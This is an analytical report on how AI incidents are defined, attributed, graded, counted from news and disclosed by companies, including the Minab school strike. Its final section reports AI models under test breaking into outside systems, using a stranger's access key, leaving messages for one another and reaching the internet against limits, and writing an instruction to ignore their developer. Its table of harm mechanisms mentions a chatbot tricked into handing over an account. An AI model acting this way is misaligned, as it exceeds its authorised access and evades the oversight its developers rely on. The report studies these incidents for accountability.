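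Harm can also come from several systems reacting to one another. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) gives the example of German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms responded to each other and prices rose without any agreement between the owners. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems wiped nearly a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. The paper criticises draft EU guidance on reporting incidents for assuming that each incident involves one system and one occurrence.

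CSET's direct link is also hard to apply in such cases. Suppose three petrol stations' algorithms have pushed up each other's prices. If any one owner had switched its algorithm off, the other two might have kept prices just as high, so no single algorithm passes the test of "the harm would not have happened without it". But drivers would have paid less if all three had been switched off. An incident tracker can solve this by applying the test to the whole group of systems and listing each one as a participant. The OECD's definition already allows for this, because it refers to "one or more AI systems".

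Lastly, editors often lack the facts. Paeth and colleagues distinguish information that somebody has but has not published from information that no longer exists, for instance because a company kept no logs. A legal duty to report would help only with the unpublished information. Paeth and colleagues also say that causation may never be known for certain, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise.

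### Judging causation: the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. At least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

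American planners were using the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence, classifies targets and recommends weapons. With its help, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late November, so most of what the public knows comes from officials who talked to reporters. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* retells the account that Bloomberg obtained, in which an analyst noticed as early as 2019 that the site had changed but recorded this in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database kept listing the school as a military facility, although satellite images showed a playground and sports markings. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*,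 staff at US Central Command relied heavily on Maven and apparently expected it to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

Palantir replies that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. In March, former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame. Military Times reports that Maven used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to rank targets by importance and to draft legal justifications for strikes. But The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had in this strike.

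Under the OECD's definition, the strike is almost certainly an AI incident. People died, and if planners handled this target through Maven, as the reports suggest, the use of an AI system led at least indirectly to their deaths. The definition doesn't require the software to have malfunctioned. The AI Incident Database's definition is even easier to meet, because an alleged harm is enough.

CSET's test is much harder to apply. There were victims who suffered harm, but the direct link to Maven is in doubt. Without Maven, planners might have taken the same coordinates from the same outdated database, and the missile would have hit the school anyway. Or they might have worked more slowly, attacked fewer places that day, and had time to look at a recent photograph. Nobody outside the investigation can tell which would have happened, and the investigators may not be able to either.

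If Maven had been there but had compared the database with recent images, it might have raised an alarm. This is plausible, since Palantir built extra tools after the strike to look for such inconsistencies, according to Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175*, which also draws on Bloomberg. But if failing to catch a human mistake counts as something the AI did, almost any decision aid will pass the test whenever its user gets something wrong. Hoffmann and Frase left out the Delhi metro crash, even though a more advanced train might not have moved without working brakes. On the public evidence, an annotator should mark the direct link as undetermined.

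There is even less evidence about Claude's role. Its presence in Maven does not show that it ranked this target, so an entry should not list it as a cause under any of the definitions. The entry could list Claude as a system that press reports have connected with the strike.

Grading each statement in the entry separately is better than using a single label such as "AI incident: yes", which would hide all of this. An editor could call a statement "established" when different kinds of evidence agree and nobody has produced evidence against it, "alleged" when it rests on one set of sources, and "disputed" when sources conflict or somebody in a position to know denies it.

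| Statement | Status | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| A missile hit the school and killed more than 100 children | Established | UN and Iranian officials and the reported US findings agree |
| The missile was American | Established | Debris from a US munition, and the reported US findings; President Trump blamed Iran but gave no evidence |
| Exact number of dead | Disputed | Totals of 168 and 175 |
| The targeting database was out of date | Alleged | Unnamed officials; no published investigation |
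| Staff relied too much on Maven | Alleged | Unnamed officials; no published investigation |
| Maven was at fault | Disputed | Palantir denies it |
| Claude helped to select this target | Unknown | Reportedly part of Maven; Amodei did not know its role |

Reports also disagree about how many people died. One total is 168 people, which is compatible with Outlook India's figure of 123 children. But Fakti.bg reports 175 dead, including 168 schoolgirls, so someone has probably confused the total number of deaths with the number of girls killed.

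An editor should also count independent sources, not articles. The New Indian Express and Fakti.bg both retell Bloomberg's report, so they add no new evidence. Every status also needs a date, because explanations can change. In March the public explanation was that humans had failed to update old data in the targeting database, and over-reliance on AI became prominent only in later reports. An entry coded in March and never revised would now be out of date.

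Paeth and colleagues describe a scheme for classifying the technical causes of incidents, called Goals, Methods and Failures. Annotators mark each cause as "known" or "potential", copy out the passage they relied on and explain their reasoning. Paeth and colleagues report applying the scheme to 188 incidents. If a whole database worked this way, an analyst could publish two totals, one for incidents with an established link to AI and one that also includes alleged links, and readers could see how much the alleged links add.

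### Grading severity with a language model

Minab takes up one line in the database however an editor codes it, and so does a fake investment advert that cost somebody $200. Severity grades are meant to show the difference. The largest attempt to grade severity is the AI Incident Tracker, which grew out of the tool Mylius built.

The original tool used a language model in two steps. First the model read all the reports about an incident, summarised them, made a structured list of the harms and sorted the incident by type of risk. Then, in a separate request, it graded the severity of each harm from that list alone, because Mylius had found that including the journalists' commentary led to wrong grades. The tool also saved a short justification for every decision so that a person could later check what had gone wrong.

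It graded ten kinds of harm, based on CSET's categories. Five are tangible: injury or death, lost money, and damage to property, to infrastructure or to the environment. The other five are intangible: toxic content, discrimination, breaches of people's rights, loss of privacy and harm to democracy. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, the current version adds psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to tell what is true) and child sexual exploitation. Each kind of harm has five severity levels, from Negligible to Catastrophic.

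In early spot checks, Mylius found that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative ran a more careful test in June 2026. Two people with backgrounds in AI research independently graded ten incidents on ten kinds of harm each, producing 100 pairs of severity grades. They then discussed their differences and settled on joint answers, and the team compared the answers of eight language models with these.

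The two people did not agree very well. On severity they scored 0.31, usually labelled "fair", on quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Several of the models scored higher than 0.31 against the joint answer. Claude Opus 4.6, which did best overall, gave the same answer 94% of the time when the team ran it repeatedly on the same incident, compared with 69% for the least consistent model.

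The models matched the humans' level of agreement, but that level was low. The comparison also slightly favours the models, because they were compared with an answer that two people had discussed, whereas each person was compared with another person's first attempt. The sample was tiny, at ten incidents. According to the tracker's main page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, no systematic validation is complete yet.

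The low human score may be partly an artefact of how kappa is calculated. Most incidents cause no harm in most of the ten categories, so two reviewers will often both write "negligible". Kappa discounts agreement that chance would also produce, so a few disagreements about the serious harms can lower it a lot.

People and models both seem to do better on narrower questions. Mengesha and colleagues asked a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, whether entries in the database fitted a SORT question, and compared its answers with those of three or four human raters. On injuries from self-driving vehicles, the average kappa was 0.69 between model and human and 0.56 between humans. On chatbots and self-harm, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68. These kappas are of a different type from the tracker's, and there were few raters, so the comparison is rough. The model was clearly worse than people at one part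 of the task, judging whether a self-driving incident had involved the specified harm (0.51 against 0.80). Still, it makes sense that "did somebody lose money to a deepfake?" is easier to answer consistently than "how bad was this, from one to five?"

### Why the grades do not add up

Mylius warns against adding the grades together to claim, for example, that AI did 12% more harm this year. The levels measure severity only within each kind of harm, so rating a privacy violation and an injury both "severe" doesn't mean they are equally bad.

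A related scale from MIT FutureTech, which draws on Mylius's and CSET's work, shows the problem with ignoring the warning. Its top level begins at a million deaths for physical harm and at $100 billion for financial loss. If the two are equally bad, a life is worth $100,000, a value few people would accept and there is no sign that anyone intended. The same level also includes the complete abolition of rights, which can't be compared in this way because it has no number attached.

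Adding severity scores also fails within a single kind of harm, because the levels are ranks, not quantities. If Negligible scores one and Catastrophic scores five, ten negligible incidents have the same total as two catastrophes. The tracker's Negligible level also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. If a news report of a wrongful arrest doesn't mention the effect on the man's mental health, the arrest gets the same grade for that harm as one that had no effect on him.

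One alternative is to grade each incident by its worst harm. MIT FutureTech told its experts to do this, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative offers it as a view in the tracker's charts. This is a reasonable way to decide what to investigate first, but it ignores every other harm. An incident that bankrupts families, separates them from their children and discriminates by nationality gets the same grade as one that does only the worst of these.

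Severity levels also leave out some aspects of harm. The OECD lists several, including how many people the harm affects, whether it is likely to happen again and whether it can be reversed. The Dutch government, for example, could repay the benefits it had wrongly withdrawn, but it could not undo the time children had spent in foster care.

Counts of people killed, injured or wrongly arrested, and of dollars lost, are more useful than severity grades for measuring harm over time. Each figure should be given as a range where the facts are disputed. These figures will often rise and fall independently. A government choosing between preventing deaths and preventing fraud still needs a way to compare them, and health economists routinely compare harms by giving explicit weights to death and to different kinds of illness. The weights are moral judgements, so whoever uses them should publish them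 next to the unweighted figures to let readers redo the sum with different weights.

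## Collecting incidents from news reports, and what such a count misses

Most AI incidents have to be found in news articles before anyone can classify them or grade their severity. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor both start from press coverage. People compile the database largely by hand, while language models compile the monitor, whose totals are roughly ten times as high.

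### How an article becomes an entry

Anyone can submit an article to the AI Incident Database through a web form. Suppose a local newspaper reports that a robotaxi blocked an ambulance. The submitter enters the article's address, title, author, publication date and full text, and can propose a date for the incident. An editor then applies the tests that Atherton and McGregor set out in the database's rulebook. The article must describe a specific event in which an identifiable AI system helped to cause harm or near harm, and the evidence must be adequate. The robotaxi article passes, but a report that a chatbot went offline for thousands of users usually doesn't, because an outage alone is not harm. If a study finds a statistical pattern without identifying any particular case, the editor files it under "issues".

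The editor also searches for an existing entry on the same event. If there is one, the editor adds the article to it as another report, and does the same with a regulator's notice if an investigation follows months later. If the event is new, the editor writes a cautious title and a neutral description of about 500 characters, and records who built the system, who used it and whom it harmed. The entry goes online after a final check against the source. The founders wanted several reports per incident. McGregor explained that people often disagree about what happened, and that more articles give users more words to search by.

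Matching articles to database entries takes work, because two stories about the same incident may have few words in common if one describes delayed paramedics and the other a regulator's letter. Whenever an editor misses a match, the database counts one event twice. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that suggests existing incidents for each new report.

Double counting can also be deliberate. Since October 2026 the rulebook has explicitly allowed separate entries for a disinformation campaign and a single deepfake within it, if both are useful to people searching the database. Editors link the two entries, so an analyst adding up harm should check those links first.

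Editors date an entry by when the event happened or the harm began. If they can't establish this, they use the date of a lawsuit, the first public report or, as a last resort, the article they started from. An entry added today can therefore raise the total for an earlier year. In September 2026, for example, the AI Incident Database added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who had used licence-plate cameras to track his estranged wife, almost four years after the article about his arrest was published.

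AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is run by volunteers. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), it too takes submissions from the public, has editors review them, and relies mainly on news and trade media.

### How the OECD's monitor works

The OECD starts with Event Registry, a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". About 1,000 events a day have something to do with AI. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes what happens to them next:

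1. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o labels each of the rest as an incident, a hazard or neither.
2. The same models label the individual articles. If most of an event's articles get a different label from the event, the event's label changes to match.
3. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and details such as the country and type of harm, using three articles from highly ranked outlets.
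4. Software finds the ten most similar entries already in the monitor, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The OECD's monitor is much faster than human editing and covers many languages, but it adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become a separate event. A fraud reported in March, with an arrest in May and a verdict in November, could become three entries in the monitor but should be only one in the AI Incident Database.

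The models also accept articles that human editors would probably reject. One entry, the OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025), summarises a year's growth in deepfakes and describes no particular event. Another, the OECD's *AI Deepfakes Cause Political, Financial, and Reputational Harm Globally* (2025), includes business advice articles, such as one from ZDNet on preparing for a deepfake attack. The monitor's stated reason for classing one of these articles as an incident is that it mentions a fraud that cost about $25 million. That fraud was an incident, but if it already had its own entry, the monitor has counted it twice.

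The OECD replaced its older machine learning methods in November 2024 and is still relabelling the earlier entries. Until it finishes, a jump in the monitor's numbers around that date could come from the change in methods.

Even the monitor's average output is unclear, because its methodology page gives about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics about AI, reports 435 incidents for January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month, or about 11 a day. That count leaves out hazards, which may explain part of the difference. Getting a precise figure requires counting the entries directly and noting the date.

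### Why totals for the same year differ

In late September 2026, the newest incident in the AI Incident Database was number 1697 and the newest report was number 7977. The true totals are probably a little lower, because editors retire the numbers of duplicates. The database had fewer than five reports per incident, compared with about fifteen when it opened.

Published totals for 2025 differ. Voice&Data, an Indian trade magazine, reported in January 2026 that the news site Cybernews had analysed the database and found 346 incidents for the year. Stanford HAI gives 362, up from 233 in 2024. A footnote in the AI Index says that the numbers keep changing, including those for earlier years, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) carries the same warning. Editors most likely added the 16 extra incidents after Cybernews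 had counted, but neither organisation has reconciled its figure with the other's. The count rose by 48% or 55% from 2024, depending on which total is used.

Neither percentage is quite a fair comparison. If an analyst counts both years on the same day, editors have had a year longer to find incidents from 2024, so the increase looks too small. If the analyst compares a new total for 2025 with an old one for 2024, the result depends on how long after the end of each year the total was taken. It would be better to count every year after the same delay, for example at the end of the following January. The database publishes dated snapshots, which make this possible.

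Totals also depend on how much time the editors have. Atherton (2025) wrote in *AI Incident Roundup* that they had worked through much of their initial backlog by around November 2024. In early 2026 an editor searched news sources in the Balkans for incidents that the database had missed (AI Incident Database, 2026). This makes the collection more complete, but recorded incidents in the Balkans will rise whether or not anything changed there. If editors logged such searches, analysts could exclude the extra entries when they look at trends.

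Stanford HAI points out that the database and the monitor both show a sharp rise in incidents, but growing press interest in AI would raise both totals. Incidents do not seem to be rising as a share of all AI news. The OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends*, a talk about the monitor, describes this share as stable, while the OECD account mentioned earlier describes it as shrinking.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, such as privacy and child safety, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Privacy's share could fall just because newspapers wrote more about deepfakes, even if the number of privacy incidents had grown.

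Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Cybernews found that ChatGPT appeared in 35 of the incidents for 2025, while Grok, Claude and Gemini appeared in 11 each. ChatGPT has many more users than Grok or Claude, so these numbers don't show which chatbot is safest. Most of the incidents had no named tool. Booth reports that the developer is unknown in more than a third of incidents since 2023. Atherton explained that when a fake advert runs on Facebook, reporters name Meta but seldom find out which software made it.

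Besides the bias towards dramatic events and news in English, Atherton and McGregor expect the database to over-represent wealthy countries and prominent companies, and to under-represent harm to marginalised groups, harm inside private organisations, and harm that looks like ordinary administration. For example, the database will probably miss the case of a family that loses its benefits because of a bad risk score in a country with few independent newspapers, and the family may not know that software was involved.

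### What the entries show about how harm happens

Incident reports collected from the news can still show how AI comes to hurt people, even if they are a poor guide to how many it hurts. Similarly, a doctor can learn from a single published case that a drug may damage the liver, without learning how often it does.

CSET used reports from the AI Incident Database to identify six mechanisms of harm. The examples below are not CSET's, and several come from entries the database added in September 2026.

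| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Someone builds a system for a harmful purpose | An app that turns photographs of real women into fake nudes |
| Misuse | Someone uses an ordinary system to do harm | A man reportedly used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack on children in Zurich |
| Attack on an AI system | Someone manipulates the system itself | A fraudster tricks a support chatbot into handing over a customer's account |
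| AI failure | The system makes an error | Note-taking software wrote in an Australian patient's record that she used illegal drugs |
| Failure of human oversight | The person who should catch an error misses it | A lawyer files a brief without checking citations that a chatbot invented |
| Integration harm | A system works as intended but does damage in its setting | Petrol stations' pricing algorithms push up one another's prices |

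CSET concludes that no single remedy will cover all of these. More accurate models would help the Australian patient but would not affect the petrol prices. The entries support this conclusion well, because a few clear cases are enough to show that a mechanism exists.

CSET also concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with how capable a model is, since many incidents involve simple systems built for one purpose. It uses this to criticise policies that single out models by the computing power used to train them. The evidence for this criticism is weaker, because simple systems such as face recognition have been in use for longer and so have had more opportunity to do harm, and a count of incidents doesn't adjust for that. And risk advocates want these policies mainly because of disasters that have not happened yet, so a record of past incidents cannot settle whether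 the policies are justified.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), the largest hand-coded study of generative AI incidents, examines who gets hurt. It combines the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC and keeps only the 499 incidents in which generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) was at fault. It leaves out the OECD's monitor because the monitor is compiled by software and uses a broader definition of an incident. Two researchers coded a tenth of the cases together as training, coded the rest separately, and resolved every disagreement by discussion.

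They found that most incidents harmed people who had not used the system. A typical victim was a woman whose face somebody had put into pornography, or a company whose employee obeyed a deepfake of the boss. Malicious use was the most common cause, contributing to 198 of the 499 incidents. Hallucination, where a model states something false as fact, contributed to 56, and failures of safety guardrails contributed to 13. Among incidents that harmed users themselves, hallucination was the most common cause.

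If this pattern holds outside the news, it affects who should act. Customers can abandon a chatbot that lies to them, which gives its developer a reason to improve it. The woman in the fake video was never a customer, and Li and colleagues argue that developers therefore have little incentive to protect people like her, so regulators probably need to supply one.

But the pattern may partly come from what journalists choose to cover. A deepfake of an actor is an easy story to write. Somebody who follows bad medical advice from a chatbot may never find out that it was bad, let alone tell a reporter. Li and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and add that people often hide their use of AI at work or university. Harm that builds up slowly, such as a loss of critical thinking, rarely appears because both databases collect single events. The coding adds some uncertainty too, because the researchers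 assumed the worst case when it was unclear whether anyone had come to harm. For example, one user had a dog put down after a chatbot recommended it, and they coded the incident as though the advice had been wrong.

An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues, which covered 639 incident reports about all kinds of AI, found almost the opposite: most of the harm fell on the person using the system, and most of it was not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences between generative and older AI, which is plausible because older systems such as face recognition cannot make fake videos. However, the earlier study used language models to classify its cases, so differences in method could also explain some of the gap.

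### A test against California's collision reports

Checking whether a news-based count tracks the real number of incidents requires a nearly complete count of the same kind of incident. California has something close to this for collisions involving self-driving cars. Companies that test the cars on public roads must report any collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and must report the miles driven every year. They face penalties if they don't comply.

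Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared these reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. They describe the comparison as covering 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, although those dates are only 74 months apart. The database had between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the companies reported between 0 and 22 collisions. (The paper also says that every month had at least one collision, so the zero may be a slip.)

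If the press covered one collision in ten every month, an analyst could correct the low count by multiplying by ten. But the database's monthly count and the monthly number of collisions barely rise and fall together. Their correlation is 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none. The database's count therefore accounts for roughly 1.5% of the month-to-month variation in collisions (0.123 squared). Late reporting doesn't explain the mismatch. When the researchers shifted one series by up to six months in either direction, the best correlation was 0.199, which is still not statistically significant.

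Abraham and colleagues then tried a coarser measure borrowed from public health. Officials who cannot trust the exact number of cases in an epidemic may still be able to say whether the disease is rare, spreading or established. The researchers defined six such phases for AI incidents, including "rare occurrence", "rapid expansion" and "endemic and unmitigated", and assigned each month to a phase based on the number of incidents and whether that number was rising.

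The database and the collision reports gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, or 13 out of 85. Some of those matches would happen by luck. For example, if one series spent 20% of its months in "rapid expansion" and the other spent 30%, they would coincide there by chance in 6% of months. Adding up this figure for every phase gives 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could:

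kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.056 / 0.903 ≈ 0.062

That is hardly better than guessing.

The method made some of this disagreement inevitable. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in a phase called "no evidenced occurrence". The collision reports never fell into that phase, so those months could not match. The phases matched in 13 of the other 39 months. Chance would give about eight matches, and five extra are not much to rely on.

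The two series also seem to cover different cars. The database's incidents include Teslas with a human driver supervising and a few cases outside California, which the researchers filter out only later in the paper. The state's reports cover only tests in California. A comparison limited to the same cars in the same state would be fairer and might give a higher correlation. The monthly correlation would still be limited, because a series that is zero more than half the time can reflect little of the other's variation.

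Abraham and colleagues also calculated incidents per mile driven from December 2020 to November 2024. The number of incidents was almost flat, while incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. They take this to suggest that incidents come from more driving rather than more dangerous cars. But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had not changed, chance would produce a slope at least this steep, up or down, about 27% of the time. The incidents also appear to come from news reports, so even a clear fall could mean that reporters had lost interest in minor robotaxi accidents.

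The researchers still think experts can learn something useful from the entries. They identified three turning points using the database and their own knowledge of the industry, but not the state's data. Waymo's first California incident, in February 2016, marked the arrival of self-driving cars on the state's roads. An incident in June 2022 marked the expansion of its rival Cruise. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise soon left the market.

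This is a sensible way to read the entries, but it was not a blind test, because anyone who follows the industry already knows what happened to Cruise. The researchers also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, and therefore that the number of incidents depends mostly on miles driven. A safety monitor can't assume this, because it has to find out whether the cars are becoming more dangerous. A better test would use a less famous technology that also has compulsory records, and ask experts to judge the trend from news entries before seeing those records.

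### Estimating the incidents that nobody recorded

If two databases collect the same kind of incident, researchers can use the overlap to estimate how many incidents both have missed. Biologists use this method to count fish. They catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 80 fish and find that 20 have marks. The second catch contained a fifth of the marked fish, so it probably contained a fifth of all the fish, and the lake holds about 400.

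For incidents the formula is:

N = n1 × n2 / m

Here n1 is the number of incidents on one list, n2 the number on the other, m the number on both, and N the estimated total. If a city's police have recorded 100 voice-cloning frauds and its banks have recorded 80, with 20 on both lists, then N = 100 × 80 / 20 = 400. The two lists contain 160 different frauds, so an estimated 240 are on neither.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Two databases that both rely on the news break this rule. Imagine that 1,000 incidents happen in a year and journalists cover 200 of them:

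| What happens (invented numbers) | Database A | Database B | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each picks covered incidents at random | 100 | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| Both favour famous incidents | 100 | 100 | 80 | 125 |
| Both pick at random, but the analyst misses half the matches | 100 | 100 | 25 | 400 |

In the top row, the formula gives 200, the correct number of incidents that reached the press. The other 800 had no chance of appearing in either database, so the overlap between the databases does not reflect them. When both databases are more likely to include famous cases, the estimate drops to 125, below the 200 that journalists covered.

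The bottom row shows the opposite error. If an analyst fails to notice that two entries describe the same event, the overlap looks too small and the estimate is too large. This could easily happen with the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, because they draw the boundaries of an incident differently. The formula gives a minimum for the true total if the analyst matches entries carefully, but otherwise the analyst cannot tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

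It would help much more to compare a news-sourced database with records that don't depend on journalists, such as insurance claims, hospital records or reports to a regulator. California's official list of collisions is close to complete, so an analyst could look up what share of them have an entry in the AI Incident Database. That share would be the reporting rate for those crashes. Abraham and colleagues compared monthly totals instead of matching individual crashes, so their study doesn't provide it. The rate would not apply to fraud or harm from chatbots, where victims often have reasons to keep quiet.

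### A blog post becomes a "study"

In *AI Incident Roundup*, published on 2 February, Atherton (2026) reviewed the 108 incidents that the AI Incident Database had added over the previous three months. The incidents were of every kind, and one dated from 2020. One heading in the post was "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian published an article headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds".

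The Irish Examiner ran the same article under a more careful headline, *AI experts say deepfakes now at 'industrial' scale*. According to the article, the database's analysis had catalogued more than a dozen recent examples of "impersonation for profit", such as a fake video of Western Australia's premier promoting an investment scheme. PaymentsJournal, a trade publication, then wrote that the database had documented more than a hundred deepfake incidents in those three months, apparently mistaking the total of 108 incidents of all kinds for a count of deepfakes.

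Abraham and colleagues, who include the database's founder, discuss the episode openly. They take the word "study" as a sign of how much the public wants someone to say where a risk stands, and how careful those who do so need to be. As a remedy, they propose that expert panels declare what phase a type of incident has reached.

"Industrial scale" could mean that fraudsters have a cheap, repeatable method that works in many countries, and a dozen varied examples are decent evidence for that. But the headline suggests that the number of victims is huge or growing fast, which the examples can't show because editors chose them from whatever the press had covered. The entries do support a more modest claim, that editors added 108 press-reported AI incidents to the database between November 2025 and January 2026, and that more than a dozen recent cases involved people using AI to impersonate someone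 for money.

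## What AI companies disclose about their own incidents, and what holds disclosure back

The companies that build and run AI systems know about many incidents that the press never reports. They keep logs of what their models did, receive complaints, and can search millions of conversations or test runs for one kind of failure. Sometimes even the victims don't notice an incident. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. The two organisations it managed to contact had not noticed anything, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

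The founders of the AI Incident Database hoped companies would share this kind of knowledge, which is why the nonprofit that runs it is called a "Collaborative". In June 2026 McGregor wrote that companies had not done so in the way the founders had hoped, and put much of the blame on the law.

### Why a record of harm is a legal risk

Someone who sues an American company for damages normally has to show that they were harmed and that the company is responsible. Before the trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Suppose a chatbot gives a diabetic woman the wrong insulin dose and she ends up in hospital. If an engineer at the company has written "third case this month, caused by the May update", her lawyers can use the note to show the jury that the company knew about the fault. Without such a record, they have to prove it some other way.

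McGregor thinks this risk is growing, because courts have begun to treat software as a product that can be defective. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while roughly 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the result. Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, settled a case over a teenager's suicide, and OpenAI faces a growing number of product liability suits. This legal exposure gives the companies best able to explain AI failures a strong reason not to put the explanations in writing.

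Companies do keep "incident analogues" such as complaints and bug reports. In the insulin case, this might be a ticket that reads "wrong dose shown". An engineer can fix the fault from the ticket, but it doesn't record that the woman went to the hospital, and the company may never find out. An analyst who counts such tickets is counting faults, and would have to contact the users to count injuries.

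McGregor's argument draws on years of consulting with researchers and governments, not on a survey of companies. The law also gives companies some reason to investigate complaints, because a jury may think worse of a company that ignored them than of one that investigated. OpenAI and Anthropic published a good deal about their own failures in 2026, but most of it concerns models that misbehaved during training or testing. Very little of it describes harm to customers, which is what people sue over, so the record fits McGregor's argument fairly well.

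### Turning incidents into engineering requirements

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. In the insulin case, a lawyer would read the file on the woman's injury and send the engineers an instruction such as "the assistant must check the units before it mentions a dose". The engineers could act on this without holding a document about who got hurt and whose fault it was.

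The details are still open, but the arrangement would presumably rely on legal privilege, which in the US generally protects what a company and its lawyers tell each other for the purpose of legal advice. Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so the woman's lawyers could still demand the chatbot's logs. A court might also decide that a report written mainly to improve the product isn't privileged.

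If it works, the products should get safer, because engineers will hear about failures that the company would otherwise have avoided recording. But nobody outside the company would learn about those failures. A doctor deciding whether to recommend the chatbot could not find out how many patients it had harmed. A rival company whose product had the same fault would have to discover it through its own patients. Somebody counting incidents from public sources could not tell whether a company had fixed a fault or hidden it.

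The proposal also fits badly with McGregor's other argument to company lawyers, that AI products are broadly getting safer and that incident reporting is the best way to support this claim. A company can't support the claim with records it refuses to show anyone. In American courts, a company that relies on privileged documents to defend itself generally has to let the other side see them.

As a compromise, companies could publish totals without the case files, such as the number of confirmed injuries per million conversations, and explain how they looked for those injuries. Plaintiffs could still use the totals, but they would reveal much less about any one case.

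### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026

The table gives the dates of some of the cases that became public in 2026. All of them happened while a company was training or testing its models.

| What happened | When | When the company knew | When it told others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems | From April | Late July | By 30 July |
| An OpenAI model used a stranger's access key while looking for revenue figures | 15 May | 25 May | 16 September |
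| An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | From about 10 July | 20 July, with warning signs from late May | 21 July |
| An OpenAI model put stray instructions into its own notes, including one to ignore its developer | 18 July | 9 August | 16 September |

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but there was no sign that it had tampered with the company's public models. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who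 was behind it. Five days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken in while searching for the answers to a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI later added that the models had also used four accounts on four other services.

It is hard to say when OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, a team saw in late May that agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 5 July the company opened a security incident after an outage, but the people in charge of it did not know about the messages or did not grasp what they meant, and testing resumed. A security alert followed on 19 July, and investigators made the connection with Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI went public one day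 after it understood what had happened, but about eight weeks after its staff saw the first signs.

ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI was unaware of the breach until Hugging Face published its post. In its first announcement, OpenAI had credited its own security team with discovering the activity. Both could be true, because the alert came three days after the post, but someone who read only the announcement would probably think OpenAI had noticed sooner than it did.

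Hugging Face, the victim, also published details sooner. By late July it had released a 23-page report, while OpenAI had added a seven-point update to its announcement (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI released its full technical report on 26 August, the same day as an independent report by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI.

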